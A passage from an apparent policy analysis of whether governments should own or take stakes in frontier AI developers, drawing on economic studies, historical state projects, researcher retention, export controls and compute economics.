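The economist János Kornai described another problem, the soft budget constraint. An organisation has one if it expects the state to cover its losses through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap loans. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of earning $5 billion. It returns $500 million on average, so a company that bears its own losses won't start it. A manager who expects the state to pay for failures sees a one in ten chance of a $4 billion profit and no risk of a loss. That manager also has little reason to stop a run that is going badly.

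Belloc (2014), in *Innovation in State-owned Enterprises*, denies that soft budgets are inherent to state ownership. The European Union generally forbids governments to prop up companies, and after its rules tightened in the 1980s, Italian state firms sometimes paid more for credit than private ones did. Governments also rescued private companies after the 2008 financial crisis. Belloc found no study that measured how soft budgets affect innovation, but he suspects that managers protected from the consequences of bad luck will take on more risky projects.

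He may well be right about basic research, because others can use what a failed project discovers. The argument is weaker for a developer in a close race, because even if the state replaces the lost money, the researchers and chips tied up in a hopeless training run aren't available for a better one.

In 1990 Poland freed prices, let in imports and told its state-owned factories that it would not rescue them, but did not immediately sell most of them. Brian Pinto, Marek Belka and Stefan Krajewski found that most manufacturers performed significantly better over the next three years. Their finding supports Kornai's view that soft budgets do damage, and Belloc's view that a state can own a company without giving it a soft budget.

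### Comparing state-owned and private companies

Most studies find that private companies do better than state-owned ones. Isaac Ehrlich and colleagues followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983 and estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership adds 1.6 to 2 percentage points to yearly productivity growth in the long run. Selling only part of an airline had little effect. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes studied 218 companies that Mexico privatized by 1992. Output rose by 54%, while employment fell by half.

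Comparisons like these can mislead, because governments choose which companies to own and which to sell. Suppose a government owns ten companies, five earning 10% a year and five earning 2%, and sells the more profitable five first to make privatization look like a success. The next year the private companies are five times as profitable as the state-owned ones, although the sale changed no company's performance. Governments also take over companies that are already in trouble, which makes state ownership look worse than it is.

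Roman Frydman and colleagues tried to remove this selection effect with data on 506 mid-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. They compared each company with its own past, and companies sold early with those sold late. Privatization still helped, but mostly by raising revenue, and mostly when outsiders bought the company instead of its own managers and workers.

During the Second World War, the US government seized German and Japanese shareholdings in American firms, so it did not pick these companies for their performance. Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin studied 17 firms in which it held between 35% and 100% of the shares, for as long as 23 years. The firms did about as well as their private competitors, though the comparison relies on only five of them, and the government was a passive investor that meant to sell. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants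 the state to hold shares in an AI developer and leave the managers alone.

Exploration may resemble AI research more than running an airline does, because in both, nobody knows in advance how to reach the goal. Jonathan Karpoff compared 35 government-funded and 57 privately funded Arctic expeditions between 1818 and 1909. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while the government ones had most of the ship losses and deaths. Those losses don't seem to have come from taking bigger risks for bigger prizes, since the government expeditions should then have made more of the discoveries. Karpoff thinks the private expeditions had better incentives and organised themselves differently as a result.

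### Innovation with a state shareholder

Zhou, Gao and Zhao (2017), in *State Ownership and Product Innovation in China*, found that a larger state share helped unlisted Chinese manufacturers spend more on research but lowered what they got out of it. The loss of efficiency was smaller in competitive industries and at start-ups. A comparison of 788 state-owned firms with 788 closely matched private firms gave similar results.

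In a separate sample of 827 listed companies, patents rose with the state's ownership share up to about 29% and fell above that. Zhou and colleagues think a minority stake gives a company access to state banks and subsidies without letting officials make its decisions. That explanation doesn't fit the listed companies well, because those with a larger state share did not spend more on research.

*Innovation at State Owned Enterprises* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe, 2018) is less favourable to minority stakes. It studied 5,171 listed European companies and found that those with a state shareholder spent about 5.6% more on research, although a controlling stake went with lower spending. Overall, companies with a state shareholder produced about 10% fewer patents. Other inventors cited these patents as often as private companies' patents, so better quality doesn't seem to have made up for the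 lower number.

Because states don't pick companies at random, Bortolotti and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time, and the main results held. Among companies short of money, the shortfall in patents was only about 3%. That may explain part of the disagreement with the Chinese study, since a state shareholder is worth more to a company that has trouble borrowing elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums from private investors, so in this respect they look more like the richer European companies. Patents are also only a rough guide to progress in AI, because companies keep many of their best methods secret.

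Other comparisons depend a lot on the setting:

- Castelnovo (2022), in *Innovation in private and state-owned enterprises*, found no significant difference in patenting between state-owned and private companies in European high-tech manufacturing from 2011 to 2018. State-owned companies were ahead in chemicals and motor vehicles.
- *Innovation of Chinese POEs and SOEs* found private companies more innovative only in China's more market-oriented provinces.
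- Ann Harrison and colleagues, whose work ITIF (2019) summarises, found that former Chinese state firms produce 26% more patents than current ones, but fewer than firms the state never owned. The former state firms still get cheaper loans and more subsidies, so selling a company doesn't necessarily harden its budget.
- According to INSEAD Knowledge, unchecked political power does less harm to the inventiveness of state-owned firms in fields like biopharma and telecommunications, where a company has to be inventive to compete.

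Belloc uses the older part of this literature to attribute the poor record of state firms to weak supervision of managers, protection from competition, corruption and political interference, rather than to state ownership itself. He thinks a well-run state could avoid all four. The results on competition fit his argument. But he accepts that state firms are usually less efficient, and a government that buys a developer can't count on avoiding conditions that often come with ownership. It would have to keep the company's rivals in business and keep its own officials out of the company's decisions, perhaps for decades.

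### Four projects that states paid for

Averages over thousands of manufacturers may be a poor guide to a single project with a president's backing. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The official sluggishness that Aschenbrenner describes came mostly before the Army took over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had top priority for scarce materials and drew on a secret account that even the vice president did not know about.

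Outside contractors did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. Groves had enough money to try several ways of making bomb material at once. When measurements in 1944 ruled out its first design for a plutonium bomb, Los Alamos reorganised around another within weeks. The project had one fixed goal and the country was at war, so people had little reason to defend a design that wouldn't work.

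Germany, the feared rival, never came close to building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with the help of stolen designs, so the American lead lasted four years.

The Apollo programme had the same advantages. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and astronauts landed on the moon in 1969 at a cost of about $25 billion. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending at its peak, and over 90% of the roughly 400,000 people on Apollo worked for contractors and universities. The only rival, the Soviet programme, also belonged to the state, so ownership does not explain why the Americans won. Soviet design bureaus fought each other for money and committed to a landing three years after the Americans did.

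Apollo lost its support once it had succeeded, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. That is a bad sign for a state AI project, which would need support for as long as its rivals kept releasing better models every few months. It is also hard to name a goal for AI as clear as landing on the moon.

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, had a fixed goal and public money too. Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 with no provision for withdrawal. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964 but carried on because it feared that France would sue for damages. The original estimate for development was £150–170 million. By the time the first passengers flew in 1976, development had cost more than £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ever flew their own Concordes in regular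 service, with 14 aircraft between them.

Boeing's supersonic airliner also relied on public money, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971, before a prototype had flown. The Soviet Tu-144 flew before Concorde but carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde therefore beat both competitors, yet the United States did better by dropping out. A state that judged its AI developer by one prestigious benchmark could similarly pursue a win that leaves it worse off.

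Airbus began in much the same way in 1969, with French and German government money and a state-owned French manufacturer among its founders. Governments lent it the money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid the loans through a levy on each aircraft sold, so the governments bore much of the loss if an aircraft failed. In the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year without a sale, and a private company might have given up at that point.

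Airbus, unlike the Concorde programme, had to build aircraft that airlines wanted, because they could always buy from Boeing. It lent four aircraft to the American carrier Eastern Airlines for six months, and Eastern then ordered 23. Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003. The World Trade Organization later found that some of the government loans to Airbus were illegal subsidies, but it also ruled against some of the American support for Boeing. France, Germany and Spain now own about a quarter of Airbus, and since 2013 they have had little say in its ordinary business.

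AI developers sell in a market more like Airbus's than Concorde's, because customers have many models to choose from and compare them constantly. But Airbus needed more than thirty years to catch up, in an industry where an aircraft design sells for decades. A state that backed an AI developer for that long could pay for dozens of generations of second-best models.

### AI developers that states founded

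Some governments already own AI developers. Abu Dhabi set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in 2020. TII's Falcon 40B led a widely used ranking of open-weight models for a while in 2023, and that September TII released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest models anyone could download. The largest model in TII's 2025 Falcon-H1 family had 34 billion parameters, compared with 180 billion for Falcon 180B.

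The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry backed from 2018, was early to build very large models. Its Wu Dao 2.0, released in 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao, are also founders of the private companies Z.ai and Moonshot, respectively. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, has specialised in models for science. Its Intern-S1, released in 2025, builds on a model from the private company Alibaba.

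None of the three institutes leads now, even among open-weight models, the best of which is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Budget explains part of this. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token it learns from. Falcon 180B learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Belfield estimates 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out six months earlier. TII therefore used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI for the final run, so it is unsurprising that its model was worse.

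Money doesn't explain everything, though. DeepSeek-V3, released by a private Chinese company in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly less than TII's Falcon 180B, and was far better. The comparison isn't quite fair to TII, because DeepSeek could draw on 15 more months of published research. Apertus did not have that disadvantage. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, nine months after DeepSeek-V3. Its largest version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, but was still weaker.

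The Swiss were not trying to build the strongest model they could. They left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, and they covered more than a thousand languages. This fits the argument of Hart and colleagues, since a public developer with weaker commercial incentives took more care over things that customers don't pay for. The figures also leave out experiments that didn't lead to a released model, and a private company with more chips can run more of those.

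Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI laboratories. These laboratories show that a public body can train a useful model, but they are a poor test of whether one could keep up with OpenAI, because none has had a budget close to OpenAI's.

### The proposals of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump confirmed that his officials were considering government stakes in the leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the White House had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would let Americans share in the profits. A few days before Trump's confirmation, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said that on the economics their ideas "aren't that far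 apart". In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company.

The proposals differ mainly in who would make the decisions afterwards.

| Proposal | What the state would get | Who would decide what to build and release |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's idea | Stakes of unknown size | Unclear, as the terms were still open |
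| OpenAI's reported plan | 5% of each leading company | The companies |
| Senator Sanders's plan | 50% of each company | The state could block decisions if its shares carried votes |
| Schneier and Sanders' plan | OpenAI and Anthropic outright, if markets reject them | Public agencies, under the oversight of Congress |
| Belfield's partnership | The lead role in a joint project for frontier training | Mainly the US government, after consulting allies and companies |

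A 5% stake would give the government no control unless the shares came with special rights like those at U.S. Steel. Existing shareholders would lose a twentieth of what they own, and research could go on as before. The companies would receive no new money. By contrast, in a May deal that Deutscher also describes, the US government agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares, including a reported 1% of the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

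The stake might even help the companies. A government that pays households a dividend from AI profits has a reason to go easy on the companies that earn them, and to be less welcoming to a newcomer in which it owns nothing. OpenAI's plan would cover all the leading developers, so it shouldn't favour one over another, but a start-up could reasonably worry about a regulator that owns shares in its competitors.

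If Senator Sanders's 50% stake carried ordinary votes, the state could block any decision that needs a majority, and it would usually win votes on its own proposals because other shareholders rarely all vote together. If the stake carried no votes, the managers would keep control but might find it harder to raise money. New investors would worry that the state might take more shares later, and they would want a lower share price to make up for that risk.

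Schneier and Nathan Sanders would put AI development entirely under public control. Public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water or electricity. Staff would get civil-service pay. The laboratories would ration training runs by public benefit and stop trying to replace people with artificial general intelligence. An agency built this way would, by design, lose its lead to any private rival that kept going.

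Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only if the markets reject the two companies, which raises Kornai's problem. They want the government to "catch the companies as they fall". Suppliers might then lend too freely to a struggling developer, hoping the state would pay its bills. The plan does rule out payments to executives and investors, which should keep the people who run the companies careful. The bills would be large, since Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are about four times the whole federal research portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

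Belfield's 2024 partnership proposal is still one of the more detailed alternatives to a purely national project. The United States, its allies and the big technology companies would start with a pilot project, put in more money if it worked and eventually merge the remaining Western projects into it. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is unlikely because the companies are enormously valuable, which is the reason Cheng and Katzke gave, and because seizing them would lead to a long court fight. The companies would still earn profits in the partnership.

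Control would still pass to the US government. Belfield considers decisions by consensus or by vote, but expects the US government to decide for itself rather than risk deadlock or defeat. The allies' main protection would be the right to leave. A threat to leave would be serious from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies make the machines and chips the project would need, so the US government might have to take their wishes into account even without giving them a vote.

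Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, including safety, security and legitimacy. The allied project ranks first on five and last on feasibility. Speed is not one of the seven, but Belfield expects the allied project to have a clear lead because its members make nearly all advanced chips. He thinks such a lead would have the advantage of removing the pressure to race. Zhou and colleagues found that state-owned firms wasted less of their research money when they had strong competitors. If the allied project absorbed every Western rival, its only remaining competitors would be China's developers.

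## Whether researchers stay and whether companies can leave

A government that took over a frontier developer would get its computers, data and model weights, but not necessarily the ability to build the next model, which depends partly on a few hundred researchers who could resign. Lighter forms of control can also drive researchers away if the rules keep them from the work they want to do.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

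Some skills, which sociologists call tacit knowledge, are hard to put into instructions. In the early 1970s Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had help from somebody who had already built one, and none managed it from published papers alone.

jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes AI research in similar terms. Researchers choose the settings for an expensive training run partly by feel, and an experiment can succeed for reasons that nobody on the team can explain. If the government gave one company's chips to another, the second company would know at once how to use them. Written methods are harder to transfer, because they often depend on the design of the first company's models. jhallard expects a model that the government seized to fall behind the best ones within a quarter.

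The American nuclear weapons programme once lost tacit knowledge through ordinary staff turnover. In the 2000s it needed more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The new batches failed at first because a modern cleaning step removed an impurity that the material needed. The original makers had never realised that the impurity mattered.

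It is less clear how much a frontier developer depends on particular people. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites data showing that Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year and that its researchers' median tenure is only 0.8 years. A company that grows steadily at this rate has a median tenure of about nine months even if nobody leaves, so the short tenure doesn't mean that people are fleeing. But it does mean that most of Anthropic's researchers had been there for less than a year when the company reached the frontier. Newcomers must either learn the tacit knowledge quickly or bring it from a competitor.

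Meta's experience suggests the opposite. It hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to the same data. jhallard adds that Meta paid tens of millions of dollars for leading researchers and, by early 2026, still hadn't regained a place among the top American developers. Buying a good team may be harder than hiring good researchers individually, though Meta could have had other problems.

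jhallard also imagines what would happen to a developer that the government forced to remove its models' refusals to do military work. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. The job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, and managers lose weeks to reorganising their teams. It is a plausible story, but an invented one.

Anthropic, the developer the US government has tried hardest to coerce, shows no such decline so far. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up over a period that includes both the Pentagon's threats and the June order. But the slowdown jhallard describes begins once the company gives in, and Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, which may have kept its staff loyal.

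Researchers may also lose some of their bargaining power as AI takes over their work. jhallard compares a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. Governments have long experience pressuring executives. Owen and Bye's test suggests that developers haven't yet automated research to that extent.

### Pay

Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee per month on wages, or more than $1.2 million a year (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A few very highly paid researchers raise such averages. The top salary on the general pay scale for US federal employees is just under $200,000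 a year.

The government could easily afford to match the companies' pay. A thousand researchers at Anthropic's average pay would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which is small next to the hundreds of billions that Anthropic has committed to computing power. The harder problem is political, because the president earns $400,000 and few legislators would want to defend paying a civil servant three times as much. Because the public pay scale doesn't bind contractors or private companies, low public pay is a serious objection to a state agency, such as the one Schneier and Sanders propose, but not to reporting duties or pre-release review.

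A government stake could reduce employees' pay by lowering the value of their shares. OpenAI's British staff received £168 million of their 2025 pay in shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). That averages about £1.5 million each. If the state took 5% of the company without paying for it, the average package would fall by about £76,000, or 3%. A 50% stake would cost the average employee about £760,000, a third of the package. The company could make up for this by issuing more shares to staff, but other shareholders would then lose more.

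### Clearances, secrecy and military work

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, and usually only citizens can get one. In 2025 a new top-secret clearance typically took about eight months, twice as long as a four-month lead over rivals. If Anthropic had to get one for every researcher and kept growing by 150% a year, nearly half its research staff would be waiting at any time.

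Instead of demanding clearances for everyone, a government could follow Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which recommends stricter checks for employees with more dangerous access. Most staff would need little more than a check against official lists. People who test unreleased models for hacking or weapons knowledge would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest vetting. A presidential memorandum in June told the Pentagon and other agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting. That help might save the companies work, because California law makes it hard for employers to investigate staff confidentially.

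Secrecy is another reason for researchers to avoid government work, because they build their reputations by publishing. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the RSA encryption method in 1973, but the agency kept his work secret until 1997, and the method is named after three MIT researchers who found it independently. Intelligence agencies have still managed to hire excellent mathematicians. Private developers have also become more secretive, and Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some of its papers for six months. An AI researcher who moved to a classified project today would therefore give up less freedom to publish than one who moved ten years ago.

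Some researchers object to military work itself. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, which is presumably part of why it lost so few staff. A state-owned developer couldn't easily turn down the Pentagon. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about similar work. The company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for "any lawful purpose" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). jhallard expects that safety researchers would be the first to leave if a company had to give up such limits.

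### How many researchers a nationality rule would affect

American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. The Economist examined the authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in December 2025. Of those at American institutions, about 35% had earned their first degree in China, about the same share in the United States, and roughly 30% elsewhere. Frontier developers publish little, so conference authors may not resemble their staff. The Economist also found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, but that list includes people in marketing and design.

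Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. The figure seems to come from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, in which about three quarters of the researchers worked at universities and most were late in their careers or retired. Lawfare's similar figure of about 70% is the foreign-born share of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers.

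These figures overstate how many people a nationality rule would affect. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens, and American export rules ordinarily treat permanent residents like citizens. Nobody has published how many people at each developer are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

Export rules can delay the work of researchers who stay. The law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. According to Just Security, the company must apply for a separate licence for each employee, include a résumé, and keep the employee off the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of some partner countries are exempt for certain technologies, but Chinese nationals are not. If a model's answers count as military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

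### The order against Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the June 2026 order put the company's own foreign employees under such a rule. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), and it flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. DW cites a warning that even employees in Canada and Britain might lose access.

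The order probably set Anthropic's research back only a few days. If it applied to 40% of the researchers, and they worked at half speed without the newest models, the company would lose three to four days of progress over 18 days. The affected researchers could still use Anthropic's older models, so half speed is probably too pessimistic.

A permanent rule of this kind would be far more serious. On the same assumptions, it would slow development by 20% and erase a four-month lead over an unaffected rival in 20 months. If the rule also kept foreign staff from working on new models at all, the slowdown would be 40% and the lead would last ten months. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that such a rule, if applied to every American developer, might make it illegal for them to build frontier models with their current staff. Just Security reports that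 officials had already considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to go home. Earlier evidence suggests that most would stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working in the United States in 2019. By 2025, after years of visa delays and several failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists, 87 were still there and only ten had gone to China. But the study ended before the order, and a sudden ban on a researcher's daily work may be a stronger reason to leave than visa delays.

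Even ten departures can matter. One of those who went to China was Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin.

The bigger loss may be people who never come to the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The Economist found that 68% of the 2025 conference authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China after graduating, compared with about a third in 2019. American policy explains only part of this, since Chinese universities and companies have also become much better places to do AI research.

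### People who work for a cause

Governments have recruited outstanding people on poor terms when the cause seemed important enough. In 1940 William Knudsen gave up the presidency of General Motors to organise war production for a dollar a year. MIT's government-funded radar laboratory grew from a few dozen people in 1940 to nearly 4,000 in 1945. The atomic bomb project hired scientists who couldn't tell their families what they were doing. It also relaxed its nationality rules for Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen who was legally an enemy alien for much of 1942 while he led the work on the first nuclear reactor.

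Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and many of the Manhattan Project's senior scientists returned to universities soon after the war. Their willingness to serve depended on a common enemy. AI researchers today, many of whom are Chinese, disagree about whether China is an enemy.

There is some evidence that a cause can still make up for low pay. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, a sixteenth of the average cost of OpenAI's British staff, and it recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. But the institute only has to test frontier models, so it needs far fewer people than a developer. jhallard observes that a surprising number of the core researchers at frontier developers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They could afford to work for a government, but also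 to quit if they disliked what it asked of them.

Researchers also leave companies that they think have too little control over AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. He called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

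Two resignations are too few to show a trend, given that Meta alone lost about 15 research scientists a week. They do show that some people leave because of weak safeguards, so a strict rule might keep a few employees as well as drive some away. Counting news stories wouldn't show which reason for leaving is more common, because people who quit over the risk of extinction have more reason to say so publicly than people who move to a competitor because they are tired of compliance forms. A safety specialist's departure may also do little to slow the next model, even if it makes that model more dangerous.

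Anthropic's history is stronger evidence that safety disputes can seriously harm a developer. Senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreeing with OpenAI about safety, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. No American developer has yet lost as much talent because of a government order.

### Why a company probably cannot leave

A company might try to escape American control by moving abroad, but it would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily use existing law to prevent such a move.

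Advanced AI chips are subject to export controls, which apply even when a company ships its own chips abroad without selling them. A frontier developer would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can also declare an unusual threat from abroad and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Any large international bank would then have to choose between serving the company and keeping its access to the American market. The president could take either measure without a vote in Congress.

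The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. New chips would also be hard to get, because the government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software. If the company secretly took its model weights, people would notice when a very capable model appeared without the long training runs needed to make it.

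Redwood Research is probably right about a sudden move. In June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict a developer's products within hours, over a much smaller matter than the loss of the whole company. The legal argument is open to some doubt, because the Supreme Court has struck down tariffs that President Trump based on the same emergency act. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a move would be a prohibition.

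A gradual move is a little more plausible. A company that doubled its computing power every year and built all the new capacity abroad would have only a quarter of its total in the United States after two years. But the government would have to tolerate the move throughout, because the same controls cover the chips that the new data centres would need. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is.

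Legislators therefore have little reason to give in when a frontier developer threatens to leave the country. But a developer that can't leave has to comply with any origin-based rule the country adopts.

### Individuals and new companies

Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their private money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough for them to compete with the American companies they left.

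The founders of Anthropic are a partial counterexample. They left OpenAI without its models and caught up within a few years, but they stayed in the United States, where they could raise money and rent computing power. Amazon alone has invested $13 billion in the company, according to The Irish Times. Mistral is a closer test of whether a company can catch up from outside the country. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023, and it has raised a lot of money but hasn't caught up with the American leaders. Researchers who leave seem able to start a serious company with what they know, but they also need a great deal of compute to lead.

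The US government has some power over individuals too. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A similar rule could keep American citizens from working for Chinese AI developers, but it would be much harder to enforce against a Chinese citizen who had gone home. China restricts foreign travel by some of its AI staff, but the US government would have more trouble defending such limits in court.

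Chinese developers may not need many of these people. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China.

If the government takes over only one American developer, its researchers can move to a competitor in the same city instead of emigrating, because Californian law doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. The developer would lose their skills, but the country would keep them. Rules that cover every American developer are harder to escape by changing jobs, but they may discourage foreigners from coming. The country would then lose new companies as well as staff. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups.

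## Computing power, money and security that a state can provide

A developer that loses researchers because of state control could still keep its lead if the state gave it enough in return. Compute is the obvious thing to offer, because all frontier developers would use more if they could get it.

### How compute becomes capability

Developers use compute to train the models they sell, run experiments and serve customers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, found that each tenfold increase in training compute lowered a model's loss, its error in predicting text, by about 11%. That is a modest improvement for ten times the spending, but the pattern held over such a wide range of compute that companies could plan around it.

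In his December 2026 essay, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. It reports a similar pattern of nearly equal loss and rising capability for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

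backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that the 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the biggest models, such as Fable 5, to have used more. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish draws a lesson for regulators, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He wants laws to cover large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations, because a threshold of 10²⁶, like California's, misses some capable ones.

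A training run of this size is cheap by the industry's standards. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that costs roughly $210 million. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The final run of a typical Claude model would cost about 2% of that. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments and serving customers.

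Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers need it to find better algorithms. Some ideas also work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might discard that technique.

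Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how researchers and compute combine:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a developer doubles its research compute and keeps the same staff, it speeds up by 37%. Cancelling a 10% slowdown requires an 11% speed-up, which by this relationship takes 26% more research compute. Cancelling a 25% slowdown takes 90% more. If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, its research compute costs about $20 billion a year. A government would then have to give the company about $5 billion worth of compute a year to make up for a 10% slowdown, or about $18 billion worth for a 25% slowdown.

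The exponents are rough guesses, and they matter a lot. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers get faster also has reason to buy them more compute. If he is right, compute from a state would make up for lost researchers better than METR's figures imply.

### Why money alone is not enough

Developers can't simply buy all the compute they want, because data centres need so much electricity. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, found that 93 large AI data centres will have a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, comparable to the electricity demand of Great Britain (as reported in Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the entire market's current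 peak demand (东方财富网, 2026, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*).

A data centre can be built in two or three years, but a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long, according to O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026). More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, though that total includes solar and wind farms.

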